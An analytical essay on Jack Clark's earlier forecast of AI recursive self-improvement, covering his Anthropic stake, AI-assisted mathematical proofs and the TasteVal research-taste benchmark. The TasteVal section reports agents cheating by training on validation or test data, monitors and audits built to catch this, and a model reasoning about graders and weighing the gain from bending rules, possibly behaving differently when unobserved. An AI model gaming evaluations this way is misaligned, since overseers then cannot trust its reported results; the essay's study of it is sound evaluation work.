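Clark's job gives him evidence that outsiders don't have. By October, Anthropic could have repeated the June essay's tests of Claude's research judgment on newer models, and Clark would have been able to see the results. Anthropic also has models that the public can't use. In issue 480, Clark describes a quantum computing proof by a start-up that was using one such model.

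None of this appears in his reasons for changing the date. He cited published mathematics and a benchmark from P-Zero Research, an outside organisation. Private evidence may have influenced him anyway, since he would be unlikely to move his forecast earlier if Anthropic's own results suggested a later date. The change is therefore some evidence about what the company was seeing, but readers can't tell how strong it is. Being an insider can also mislead him. His colleagues give AI the work they think it can do, so he hears a lot about its successes and may hear less about the work nobody has tried to give it.

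Clark has a financial interest in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares throughout the period in which his forecast moved. On 1 June, three days before his essay with Favaro came out, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a sale of shares. On 26 October, two weeks after Clark's new forecast, Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing.

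Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in the year, and *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) cited reports that this could rise to $1.5 trillion or $2 trillion. The article also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors in a company with losses like that are paying for what they think it will become, and an AI that can do the work of its own developers would be worth a great deal. Clark had appeared on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in September with a fortune of $15.5 billion, according to 字母榜. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock priced at the earlier valuation, a rise to $1.5 trillion would be worth more than $8 billion to him. The public share sale went ahead in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic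 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

These grounds alone don't justify treating the forecast as a sales pitch. Clark put it in the middle of a newsletter, without a number, and a co-founder who wanted to excite investors had better ways to do it. He also called for "unusual and serious rules" for AI companies and for slower, more deliberate development in his IMF lecture. Ortutay and Condon noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for slowing the most advanced AI only weeks before the filing. Investors don't usually welcome such rules or a slowdown. But they can also read a warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control as a sign that it is powerful, so the warnings don't rule out a commercial motive.

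Clark has acknowledged part of the problem. Introducing the lecture in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) called himself both "a narrator of what is happening in AI" and one of the people making it happen, and wrote that he was trying to be truthful and clear about his own culpability. He admits responsibility for the technology there but doesn't address the money.

Clark's stake in Anthropic is a reason for caution about his forecasts in general, but it explains this change less well, because he already owned the stake in May, when he put 2027 at only 30%. The share sale was closer in October, which may have mattered. But he also had five more months of results in mathematics and a new benchmark to consider, and readers can check both themselves.

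## Creativity as the missing ability, and the results in mathematics

Clark's new date rests on a premise about whether AI research requires new ideas or only engineering. If engineering were enough, AI could take over the research as soon as it had mastered engineering, and in May he thought it nearly had. If the research also requires new ideas, the date depends on when AI can come up with them.

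In the May essay, Clark asked whether AI research was more like discovering general relativity or more like Lego, and mostly chose Lego. He thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but might not have to, because even "relatively uncreative" systems could push themselves forward, though more slowly. But when he explained why he didn't expect the event in 2027, he wrote that AI research has "some requirement" for creativity and unorthodox insights. That makes creativity necessary for full RSI, rather than something that only affects how soon it happens.

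Evidence that AI is becoming more creative supports an earlier date whether creativity is required for self-improvement or only speeds it up, but it should move the forecast much more if creativity is required. In October, Clark called creativity "a key variable for how fast" AI could learn to improve itself, which is closer to the view that it only affects the speed.

The line Clark quoted in October comes from the May passage about 2027, so the progress he described took only about five months. The line also had an exception in brackets: some results in mathematics were already "suggestive" of creativity.

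Those early results were modest. In one project Clark described, mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and thought one was of mild wider interest. In another, mathematicians proved a new result with "very substantial input" from Gemini. Clark wasn't sure what to make of this. He wrote that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI, so results there might not indicate much about other fields. He also mentioned Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016, startling Go experts. Ten years later, he could think of no flash of insight by an AI that had replaced it as the standard example, and he counted this as weak evidence against AI creativity.

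Nearly all the evidence in Clark's May argument, including the benchmarks, concerned routine research, where a forecaster can extend a trend to estimate a date. For new ideas, he had a few suggestive results and no trend, yet his 60% estimate required both abilities. He assumed that if models kept scaling up, they might become creative enough to substitute for human researchers.

Even new ideas might not start a self-sustaining loop. A system that automates routine research resembles the build system that programmers use to turn code into a finished product. It saves a lot of labor, but running it again doesn't improve the product, and it tends to break when someone tries something unusual. Each new model would still need months of training and thousands of chips. Human researchers have had ideas about AI for decades without starting such a loop, so an AI whose ideas were about as good as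 theirs, for the same computing time, might only continue progress at the same pace. This is a good objection to expecting an intelligence explosion, but Clark's forecast doesn't depend on one.

### Clark's doubts between the two forecasts

In *Import AI 467*, nine issues before he changed his date, Clark still thought that AI lacked creativity. He described an experiment by researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations to test whether an AI could do original AI research. They took the central questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the questions, and the researchers who had written the papers graded its work as they would a conference submission.

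The authors rejected both attempts, one with the lowest verdict, "Strong Reject". The agents had solved the engineering problems but contributed nothing new, and their prose was impenetrable. They committed early to a few lines of research, had trouble abandoning the unpromising ones and didn't respond to feedback on their experimental design. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors were comparing the AI's answers with their own, which may have made them harsher. Clark still took the result as some evidence against early self-improvement, and wrote that the singularity could be delayed.

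The next item in the same issue gave contrary evidence. OpenAI had used an unreleased version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Clark wrote that AI was now competing in "ballparks where creativity was thought to make a difference". He said this could mean either that AI was beginning to show creative intuition or that it could now solve extremely hard problems once people had set the direction. He thought it remained to be seen whether AI could come up with its own questions.

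Clark was still hedging on the same point in October when he wrote about "creative-seeming" breakthroughs. The forecast depends on whether a model can produce new ideas that work, in AI research as well as in mathematics, not on whether it is creative in some deeper sense.

Clark didn't name any breakthroughs in the October item, but in his lecture to the IMF five days later he named the Navier-Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several Erdős problems. One of the best-known Erdős results came 16 days after the May essay, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The Navier-Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture were more famous, and AI had solved both by 12 October.

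### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Ott-Heinrich Keller formally stated it in 1939, and Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the coming century, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take in a few numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where it isn't zero, the map can be undone, at least for nearby points. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian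 Conjecture*, 2026).

Alpöge's post contained a map that breaks this rule, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so by the conjecture it should have an inverse. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). The output alone therefore doesn't determine the input, so no inverse exists. A reader can check this with a few minutes of arithmetic.

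Alpöge credited his friend Akhil Mathew, of the University of Chicago, with asking about the problem, and the model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. This looked creative because mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture true, and nothing in its wording suggests where to look for a counterexample. Trying every possibility would not have worked, because a map of this size, with three variables and terms up to the seventh degree, has 360 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to test, so Claude must have had some way of narrowing the search.

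But the map came without an explanation of why it works. "It would be nice to be able to tell a story", Mathew said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Chavez Calva also argues, in *Counterexample Machines*, that AI is unusually well suited to finding counterexamples, because one explicit case settles the question, while a proof has to cover infinitely many cases. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, thought in July that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible-sounding filler.

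### The Navier-Stokes problem

Seven weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody could check this result with a few minutes of arithmetic. People use the equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where some part of it speeds up without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against this by smoothing out the motion. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the answer.

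OpenAI's system proved that a singularity can form. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the difficulty was making the fluid break down through its own motion, without applying an infinite force. Several terms in the equations have to become enormous and cancel almost exactly, leaving only the smooth force.

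Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had already worked out most of the strategy. They had built singularities out of an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force. But the total force of the combined layers might not be smooth, which the prize problem does not allow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes keeping the force smooth as the remaining difficulty, and the AI appears to have supplied this step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

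People at OpenAI also made important choices during the search. After hearing rumors on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, they set their agents to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups different versions of each problem, including the claims that fluids always stay smooth and that they can break down. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, the staff decided that Navier-Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them the new solution. They encouraged the groups to try varied approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and share them. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, Quanta Magazine reported.

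Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, also got this far with the strategy, having worked on it for about a year with the help of AI models. According to Scientific American, their progress was slow until August, when they proved a breakdown in the simpler equations without viscosity. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it became public. But it said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

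The result is still much better evidence of creativity than the 13 Erdős solutions Clark had in May. The agents found a step that the experts who invented the strategy had not found, in a proof that left no room for filler, but they did not invent the strategy itself. In AI research, the comparable achievement would be making a promising new design work after someone else had thought of it, rather than inventing the transformer. That might be enough for full RSI, since Clark believes most new models need no idea as big as the transformer. But people chose the most promising problem and decided when to move resources to it, and both decisions are part of research taste.

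### What the IMF lecture adds

In the lecture, Clark expanded on the argument he had made in a few lines in his October item. He said that in many of the mathematical results, AI supplied "core insights that made the solution possible". He then gave figures to show that the progress was broad.

FrontierMath is a test of hundreds of hard problems written by professional mathematicians. When it came out in November 2024, the best models scored 2%, and by the time of the lecture they scored 94%. TheoPhysEval has 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, so models can't have read the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored in the high eighties at first. When the physicists reviewed the answers marked wrong, Astra's replies still gave its own answers as correct and the experts' as wrong. The experts checked and found subtle errors in several of their own calculations. After the corrections,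 Astra had 49 of the 50 right.

Both tests measure how well a model answers questions that people have already asked, and neither requires it to choose a question itself. The disputed physics answers are more interesting than the final score because a good researcher needs to know when to trust a surprising result over an expert's opinion, and Astra did that correctly several times. But the physicists could settle each dispute by redoing the calculation, which isn't possible for many disagreements in AI research.

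Clark's central claim was that frontier science tests AI for creativity, which he called "one of the last frontiers of AI capability". If AI can solve scientific problems creatively, he argued, its ability should carry over to many other fields, "including certainly AI research itself". In support, he pointed out that most of these uses rely on the same frontier model, whatever the field. He also gave examples outside mathematics, including viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch. Biology is a better comparison for AI research than mathematics, because biologists, like AI researchers, have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. But Clark didn't explain how much of the thinking in those projects came from the AI, so the examples add only a little to his argument.

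### From proofs to experiments

The most important difference between mathematics and AI research is how researchers check whether an idea is right. OpenAI's agents wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean also played a major role in Buckmaster and Alpöge's project, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Writing and checking the Navier-Stokes proof in Lean took GPT-6 Astra 17 hours. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but after that a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing.

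AI research rarely offers such a test. To find out whether a new training method is better, someone has to train a model with it, and the result varies from run to run. The cost of each test limits how much a researcher can achieve by guessing. If one idea in 10,000 works, finding a good one costs about $100 on average when each test costs a cent, and about $100 million when each test costs $10,000. When tests are that expensive, an AI has to pick out the promising ideas before it tests any.

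Noise causes a second problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in 1,000 is a real improvement and the experiment wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, about 50 bad ones will pass along with the good one, so only about 2% of the apparent successes are real. Researchers can repeat the experiments to weed out the others, but that takes more computing time. An AI could therefore be excellent at mathematics and still waste most of a laboratory's computing time.

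Companies that automate their own work have run into this limit. The Chinese company Zhipu used its GLM-5.3 model to prepare a faster version for release, and in under two weeks its agent tripled the amount of work the system could handle. Clark reported in issue 474 that Zhipu advised others to give agents feedback that points to a specific part of the code, arrives quickly and cheaply, and supports an objective verdict. Lean provides all of this, but a full-size training run takes weeks, is very expensive and may not reveal which of several changes helped. In the next issue, Clark covered a paper by Google DeepMind researchers who expect physical resources and empirical testing to hold back AI scientists more than a shortage of plausible ideas.

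Small experiments are cheaper, but their results often don't hold at full scale, as Anthropic found with the method its Claude agents developed for the AI safety problem in April. Clark reported that those agents also tended to converge on the same few ideas, so a person had to give each one a different direction to explore. OpenAI's staff did much the same for the groups working on Navier-Stokes.

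Two points favor Clark. First, Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, so for most of the 88 hours the Navier-Stokes agents had to judge for themselves which unfinished approaches deserved more work. An AI researcher has to make the same kind of judgment about a half-finished project. Second, AI research already has an overall goal, which is to build a better model. An AI would have to break that goal down into smaller questions worth testing, but they wouldn't need to be as original as Riemann's or Keller's. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions, but he was talking about mathematics, where a good question can come from anywhere. AI research may be somewhat easier in this respect.

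The results in mathematics justify moving the forecast earlier, though on their own they support a modest change better than a large one. In May, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that language models would ever have an important new idea, and by October that position was very hard to defend. But an AI that could solve the Navier-Stokes problem might still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. The rejected conference papers suggest that this combination is possible but don't prove it, because Claude Opus 4.8 was a weaker model than the ones that produced the biggest mathematical results.

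The mathematical evidence grew stronger after Clark's forecast. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

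In March, mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, wrote that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas of that kind. He thought the skill seemed similar to the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models, but took seriously the possibility that it doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

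## How TasteVal measures research judgment and what it found

Clark's other reason for moving his forecast was TasteVal, a benchmark in which a model has to improve a machine-learning system by choosing which experiments to run. Each experiment uses up part of a fixed supply of computing time, so the model can't try thousands of ideas and has to pick promising ones. The results in mathematics left it unclear whether models have this skill.

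*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a problem and tests only how well it designs experiments and interprets the results. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research, who call this ability experimental research taste, released the benchmark on 5 October, a week before Clark's newsletter. Both had earlier helped create MLE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Clark's May essay.

Research taste is hard to score because good researchers often disagree about which ideas are promising. One approach is to treat their opinions as the correct answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and measured how often their choices matched those of experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs, people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time,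 compared with 50% for guessing. But this kind of test can't show that a model has better judgment than the researchers, because every disagreement counts against the model.

TasteVal scores the outcome of the research instead, and measures taste in computing time. If two researchers reach the same result and one uses half as much computing, that researcher has twice the experimental taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) had already described taste as a multiplier on computing efficiency, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more with less computing. The unit is also convenient for forecasters, who can treat better taste as if it were extra chips. Three forecasters from the AI Futures Project supported the design of TasteVal.

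### A run from start to finish

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so they don't end up in future models' training data, but they published an example. The goal is to choose training text in nine languages for a small language model. The text comes from a pool of about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text, including spam, menus and cookie notices, and the model will train on only 500 million of them. The training script allows changes to only a few settings, such as the learning rate. The score is the model's average error at predicting clean text it hasn't seen, with every language counting equally.

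The equal weighting makes this harder because the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share of the training text is about 55 million tokens per language, so the Zulu pages would have to repeat more than four times. A researcher has to find out whether that much repetition still helps, how strictly to filter the pages when there are so few, and whether text in another language would be a better use of the space. The rules allow deleting text and using other AI models to rank pages, but not translating pages or writing new ones.

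The model under test plays the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip for AI work) and reports the results. In the published example, the first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later ideas. The Researcher then reads the error for each language and decides what to try next. It works on one experiment at a time, and during the run it can watch the training curves, search the web or cancel the experiment.

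The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model plays the Researcher. The human experts direct the same Coder, which isn't told whether a person or a model wrote its instructions. Without a shared Coder, a model with worse ideas could still score well by writing better code.

Two monitors, also running Opus 4.8, check that the Researcher makes all the research decisions. The experiment monitor rejects any description from the Researcher that leaves research decisions open or dictates how to write the code. On 30 trial descriptions, its decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's own every time. The report monitor sends back any report from the Coder that interprets the results or suggests a next step. Another copy of Opus 4.8, the Liaison, can tell the Researcher how the work is going but not what to do about it. People asked the Liaison a median of 28 questions per run, compared with four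 in the model runs that used it at all.

Each submission gets two scores from separate datasets. The Researcher can see the validation score and use it as a guide. The test score stays hidden until the end and decides the result, so the Researcher gains nothing by fitting its solution to quirks of the validation data. The Researcher can choose one submission as its official entry. If it doesn't, the submission with the best validation score counts.

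A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Chip time includes only the hours when the chip is working, so time the Researcher spends thinking while the chip is idle counts only toward the 120 hours. The 120-hour limit ended 1.3% of the model runs and none of the human runs.

### The tasks and the people

The eight tasks cover several parts of AI development, including choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling people's preferences, and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all of them. Before using a task, they checked its specification, looked through trial runs by AI agents for errors, and had a person try to cheat the scoring and then solve the task honestly.

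TasteVal tested 20 models, from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. Each model attempted every task six times, for a total of 48 runs per model. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives Opus 5.5's release date as 22 September 2026, so the model was less than two weeks old when the results appeared.

The 24 experts behind the human scores had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft Research. The best attempt on each task became the standard, which is harder to match than the average expert's result. But only three experts on average attempted each task, and their results varied widely, so a different group could have made the models look noticeably better or worse.

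### The two multipliers

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs to reach a score / chip-hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model reaches the same result in 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. A multiplier of 0.5 would mean the model needed twice as much chip time as the expert.

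Jaffe and Sherburn can only compare the model's and the expert's times at a score both reached, so they use the lower of the two final scores. For example, on a scale where a simple starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, a model might reach 0.6 at hour 40 and then run out of time. Nobody knows when, or whether, it would have reached 1. But if the expert passed 0.6 after four hours, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1. If the model's final score is higher than the expert's, they compare times at the expert's final score instead.

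The performance multiplier ignores how quickly anyone got there and compares only the final results:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − starting score) / (expert's final score − starting score)

The starting score is the simple solution's score. Suppose the score measures error, so lower is better, and the simple solution has an error of 5.0. If the expert reduces it to 4.0 and the model reduces it to 3.9, the multiplier is (3.9 − 5.0) / (4.0 − 5.0) = 1.1, which means the model's improvement was 10% larger than the expert's.

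The same run can score very differently on the two measures because the last improvements usually take the longest. An expert might make 90% of their total improvement in 15 hours and need another 25 hours for the rest. A model that was only slightly ahead throughout could reach the expert's final score in half the time, which would give it a compute multiplier of 2 but a performance multiplier of perhaps 1.1.

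Comparing every model directly with the experts creates problems for both weak and very strong models. A weak model can finish below the expert's first submission. The calculation then uses the time of that submission, however bad the model is, so it can't separate a poor model from a terrible one. A very strong model can pass the expert's best result halfway through its run, and nothing it achieves afterwards affects the multiplier.

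Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three reference points: GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in time and then convert the result to the human scale. Models that they can sensibly compare with two neighbouring references supply the conversion rate. Suppose that one of these models has a multiplier of 0.8 against the experts and 0.5 against Opus 5.0. Opus 5.0 would then be 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as efficient as the experts. A newer model with a multiplier of 1.4 against Opus 5.0 would get 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24 on the human scale. (These numbers are made up, and the real calculation does this task by task, because the rates differ by up to ninefold between tasks.)

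Since people have no release date, TasteVal assigns the experts that of Opus 4.8, which Maier gives as 28 May. Opus 5.0 followed on 24 July, and the changeover from the experts to Opus 5.0 as the point of comparison falls halfway between those dates, in late June. Opus 5.5's score is therefore converted from a comparison with Opus 5.0. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead measured every model directly against the experts, the doubling time barely changed.

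### What the models scored

These are the results for ten of the models, with 95% intervals for the compute multiplier:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.78 |
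| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the experts needed 7% of o1's computing budget, or just under three hours, to match its final score. Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half the computing they used. It is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 probably beat the experts too, but their intervals extend below 1, so each could be somewhat worse.

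To calculate the intervals, Jaffe and Sherburn drew eight tasks at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, drew runs within each task the same way, and recalculated everything. They did this 1,000 times. The intervals are wide mainly because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. A draw with more tasks that suit AI raises all the models' scores together, so it changes the level of the trend much more than its slope. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's score.

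The intervals also don't account for the chance that other experts would have set a different standard, because each draw used the same human attempts. That makes the claim that Opus 5.5 beats the best experts less certain than the range of 1.15 to 4.37 alone suggests. The doubling time depends much less on who the experts were, because a uniformly higher standard would lower every model's multiplier by the same proportion.

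On average, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. The chip accounts for little of the difference, since 40 hours cost $100 for either at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Nearly all the rest of the human cost is salary. The median expert worked 67 hours, which comes to almost $8,000 at $119 an hour. The ratio wouldn't carry over to a frontier laboratory's largest experiments. If one training run costs $1 million in chip time, saving $9,000 on the person who designed it matters far less than getting the same result from half the chips.

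The experts also worked differently from the models, proposing about 49 experiments per run and usually changing one thing at a time. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each proposed about 24, and Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to luck. The models were therefore worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise, but the best models still did better overall.

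Newer models also make better use of long runs. Older ones such as o1 often found one workable solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after hour 30 in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models if given more time.

### Locating the break in the trend

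Clark wrote that research taste seemed to have grown much more slowly before about the end of 2025. His claim rests on a statistical test for a change in the trend. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is the same height, steady growth is a straight line. Jaffe and Sherburn first fitted one line through the compute multipliers of the 17 models that were at the frontier when released. The line fitted poorly. The earliest and latest models lay above it and those in between lay below it, as they would if growth had been slow and then fast.

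They then split the data at each model release date that left at least three models on each side, and fitted a separate line to each part. The Chow F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one, was highest (26.5) for a split on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. With that split, two lines explain 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the multipliers, compared with 82% for one line.

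Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and trying enough dates will turn up a split that looks good by chance. To test for this, Jaffe and Sherburn generated 3,000 artificial series that followed a single line with realistic scatter, and ran the same search on each. Fewer than one in 1,000 produced a break as sharp as the one in the real data.

Before the break, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54). Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). GPT-5.2 scored 0.28 and Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 a little over nine months later, an eightfold rise that also works out to roughly one doubling every three months. The performance multiplier shows no significant break and has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

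The interval on the doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months, covers a wide range of growth rates. In a year, the multiplier would grow about 130-fold if it doubled every 1.7 months, 16-fold if every 3.0 months, and about fivefold if every 5.0 months. Even fivefold growth is faster than the best estimate for the years before the break, when the multiplier didn't quite double in a year.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the search on resampled data, it chose 11 December 48% of the time and the release of GPT-5.4 20% of the time, and most of the other choices were also nearby releases. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months already accounts for this uncertainty about the date. Only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, and they are spread over two and a half years, so the slow early trend is based on little data.

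A trend this short could also depend heavily on its last few points. Jaffe and Sherburn left out the two newest models and still found a break in 82% of their resampled data sets, with a median doubling time of 3.0 months. Under all the other changes they tried, the median stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months and a break appeared at least 91% of the time. The models ranked nearly the same when Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the first ten hours of each run instead of the full 40-hour budget, but shorter budgets gave longer doubling times. Some of the recent progress therefore seems to come from what models do late in a run, which fits with Fable 5.1's better record after hour 30.

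### Checks on the method

A researcher who can't see the code might miss problems obvious to whoever wrote it, so separating the Researcher from the Coder could make models look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks, six times each. It scored 0.80 (0.38 to 1.80) working alone and 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) with the usual separate Coder. The single agent did about three times as many training runs, checked its score about half as often, and cost $101 per run in model fees rather than $190.

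This is reassuring but not conclusive. The ratio between the two scores has an interval of 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still be lowering or raising the multiplier substantially, and the comparison covers only one model and no people. The experts may have had more trouble with the arrangement than the models did, since most researchers don't normally have to explain every experiment to an AI agent that doesn't fill in gaps. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per run from experts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5, usually because the description left something out. Rejections used no chip time, and the experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten chip-hours than in the first ten. Jaffe and Sherburn don't take the rejections as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back, but Opus 5.5's lead may still partly reflect its fluency in writing instructions for another Claude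 model.

Cheating was a more serious worry, because Rao had pointed to agents that trained on the test questions in PostTrainBench. An audit after each run checked for broken rules. If the official submission broke one, the run was scored on a submission that didn't, or, if there were none, it got the score of the simple starting solution. The audit found no violations in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting. Kimi K2.5 had the highest violation rate, at 10%. The most common violation was training on the validation data.

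The models at the top of the table therefore didn't get there by cheating, at least not in any way the audit could detect. The audit is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Jaffe and Sherburn credit the low rates partly to prompts and tasks they designed to discourage cheating. They also reviewed 16 of Fable 5.1's runs, mostly with the help of Fable 5.1 itself, and in about half of them the model had written about a "grader" or "verifier" besides the scoring script. When a rule was ambiguous, it generally followed the stricter reading. In one case it reasoned that the harm of disqualification would outweigh the "modest gain" it might get from bending the rule. It may be less careful when it doesn't expect its work to be inspected.

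The last check varied thinking time, which doesn't count toward the 40 hours. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested a version that had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, set conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the research literature much more widely. On six of the tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at the normal maximum setting and cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped, but a 1.38-fold gain would equal about six weeks of progress on the recent trend.

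More thinking seems to partly substitute for running more experiments, but a laboratory's AI researchers would do that thinking on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

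## What TasteVal does and does not show about self-improvement

Claude Opus 5.5 already makes better use of a fixed amount of chip time than the best of TasteVal's experts, yet Clark, who cited the benchmark, still put full recursive self-improvement in the future. Reaching it would take either a much bigger lead over people or abilities that TasteVal doesn't test, and most of the evidence suggests the second.

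### Quicker results and better results

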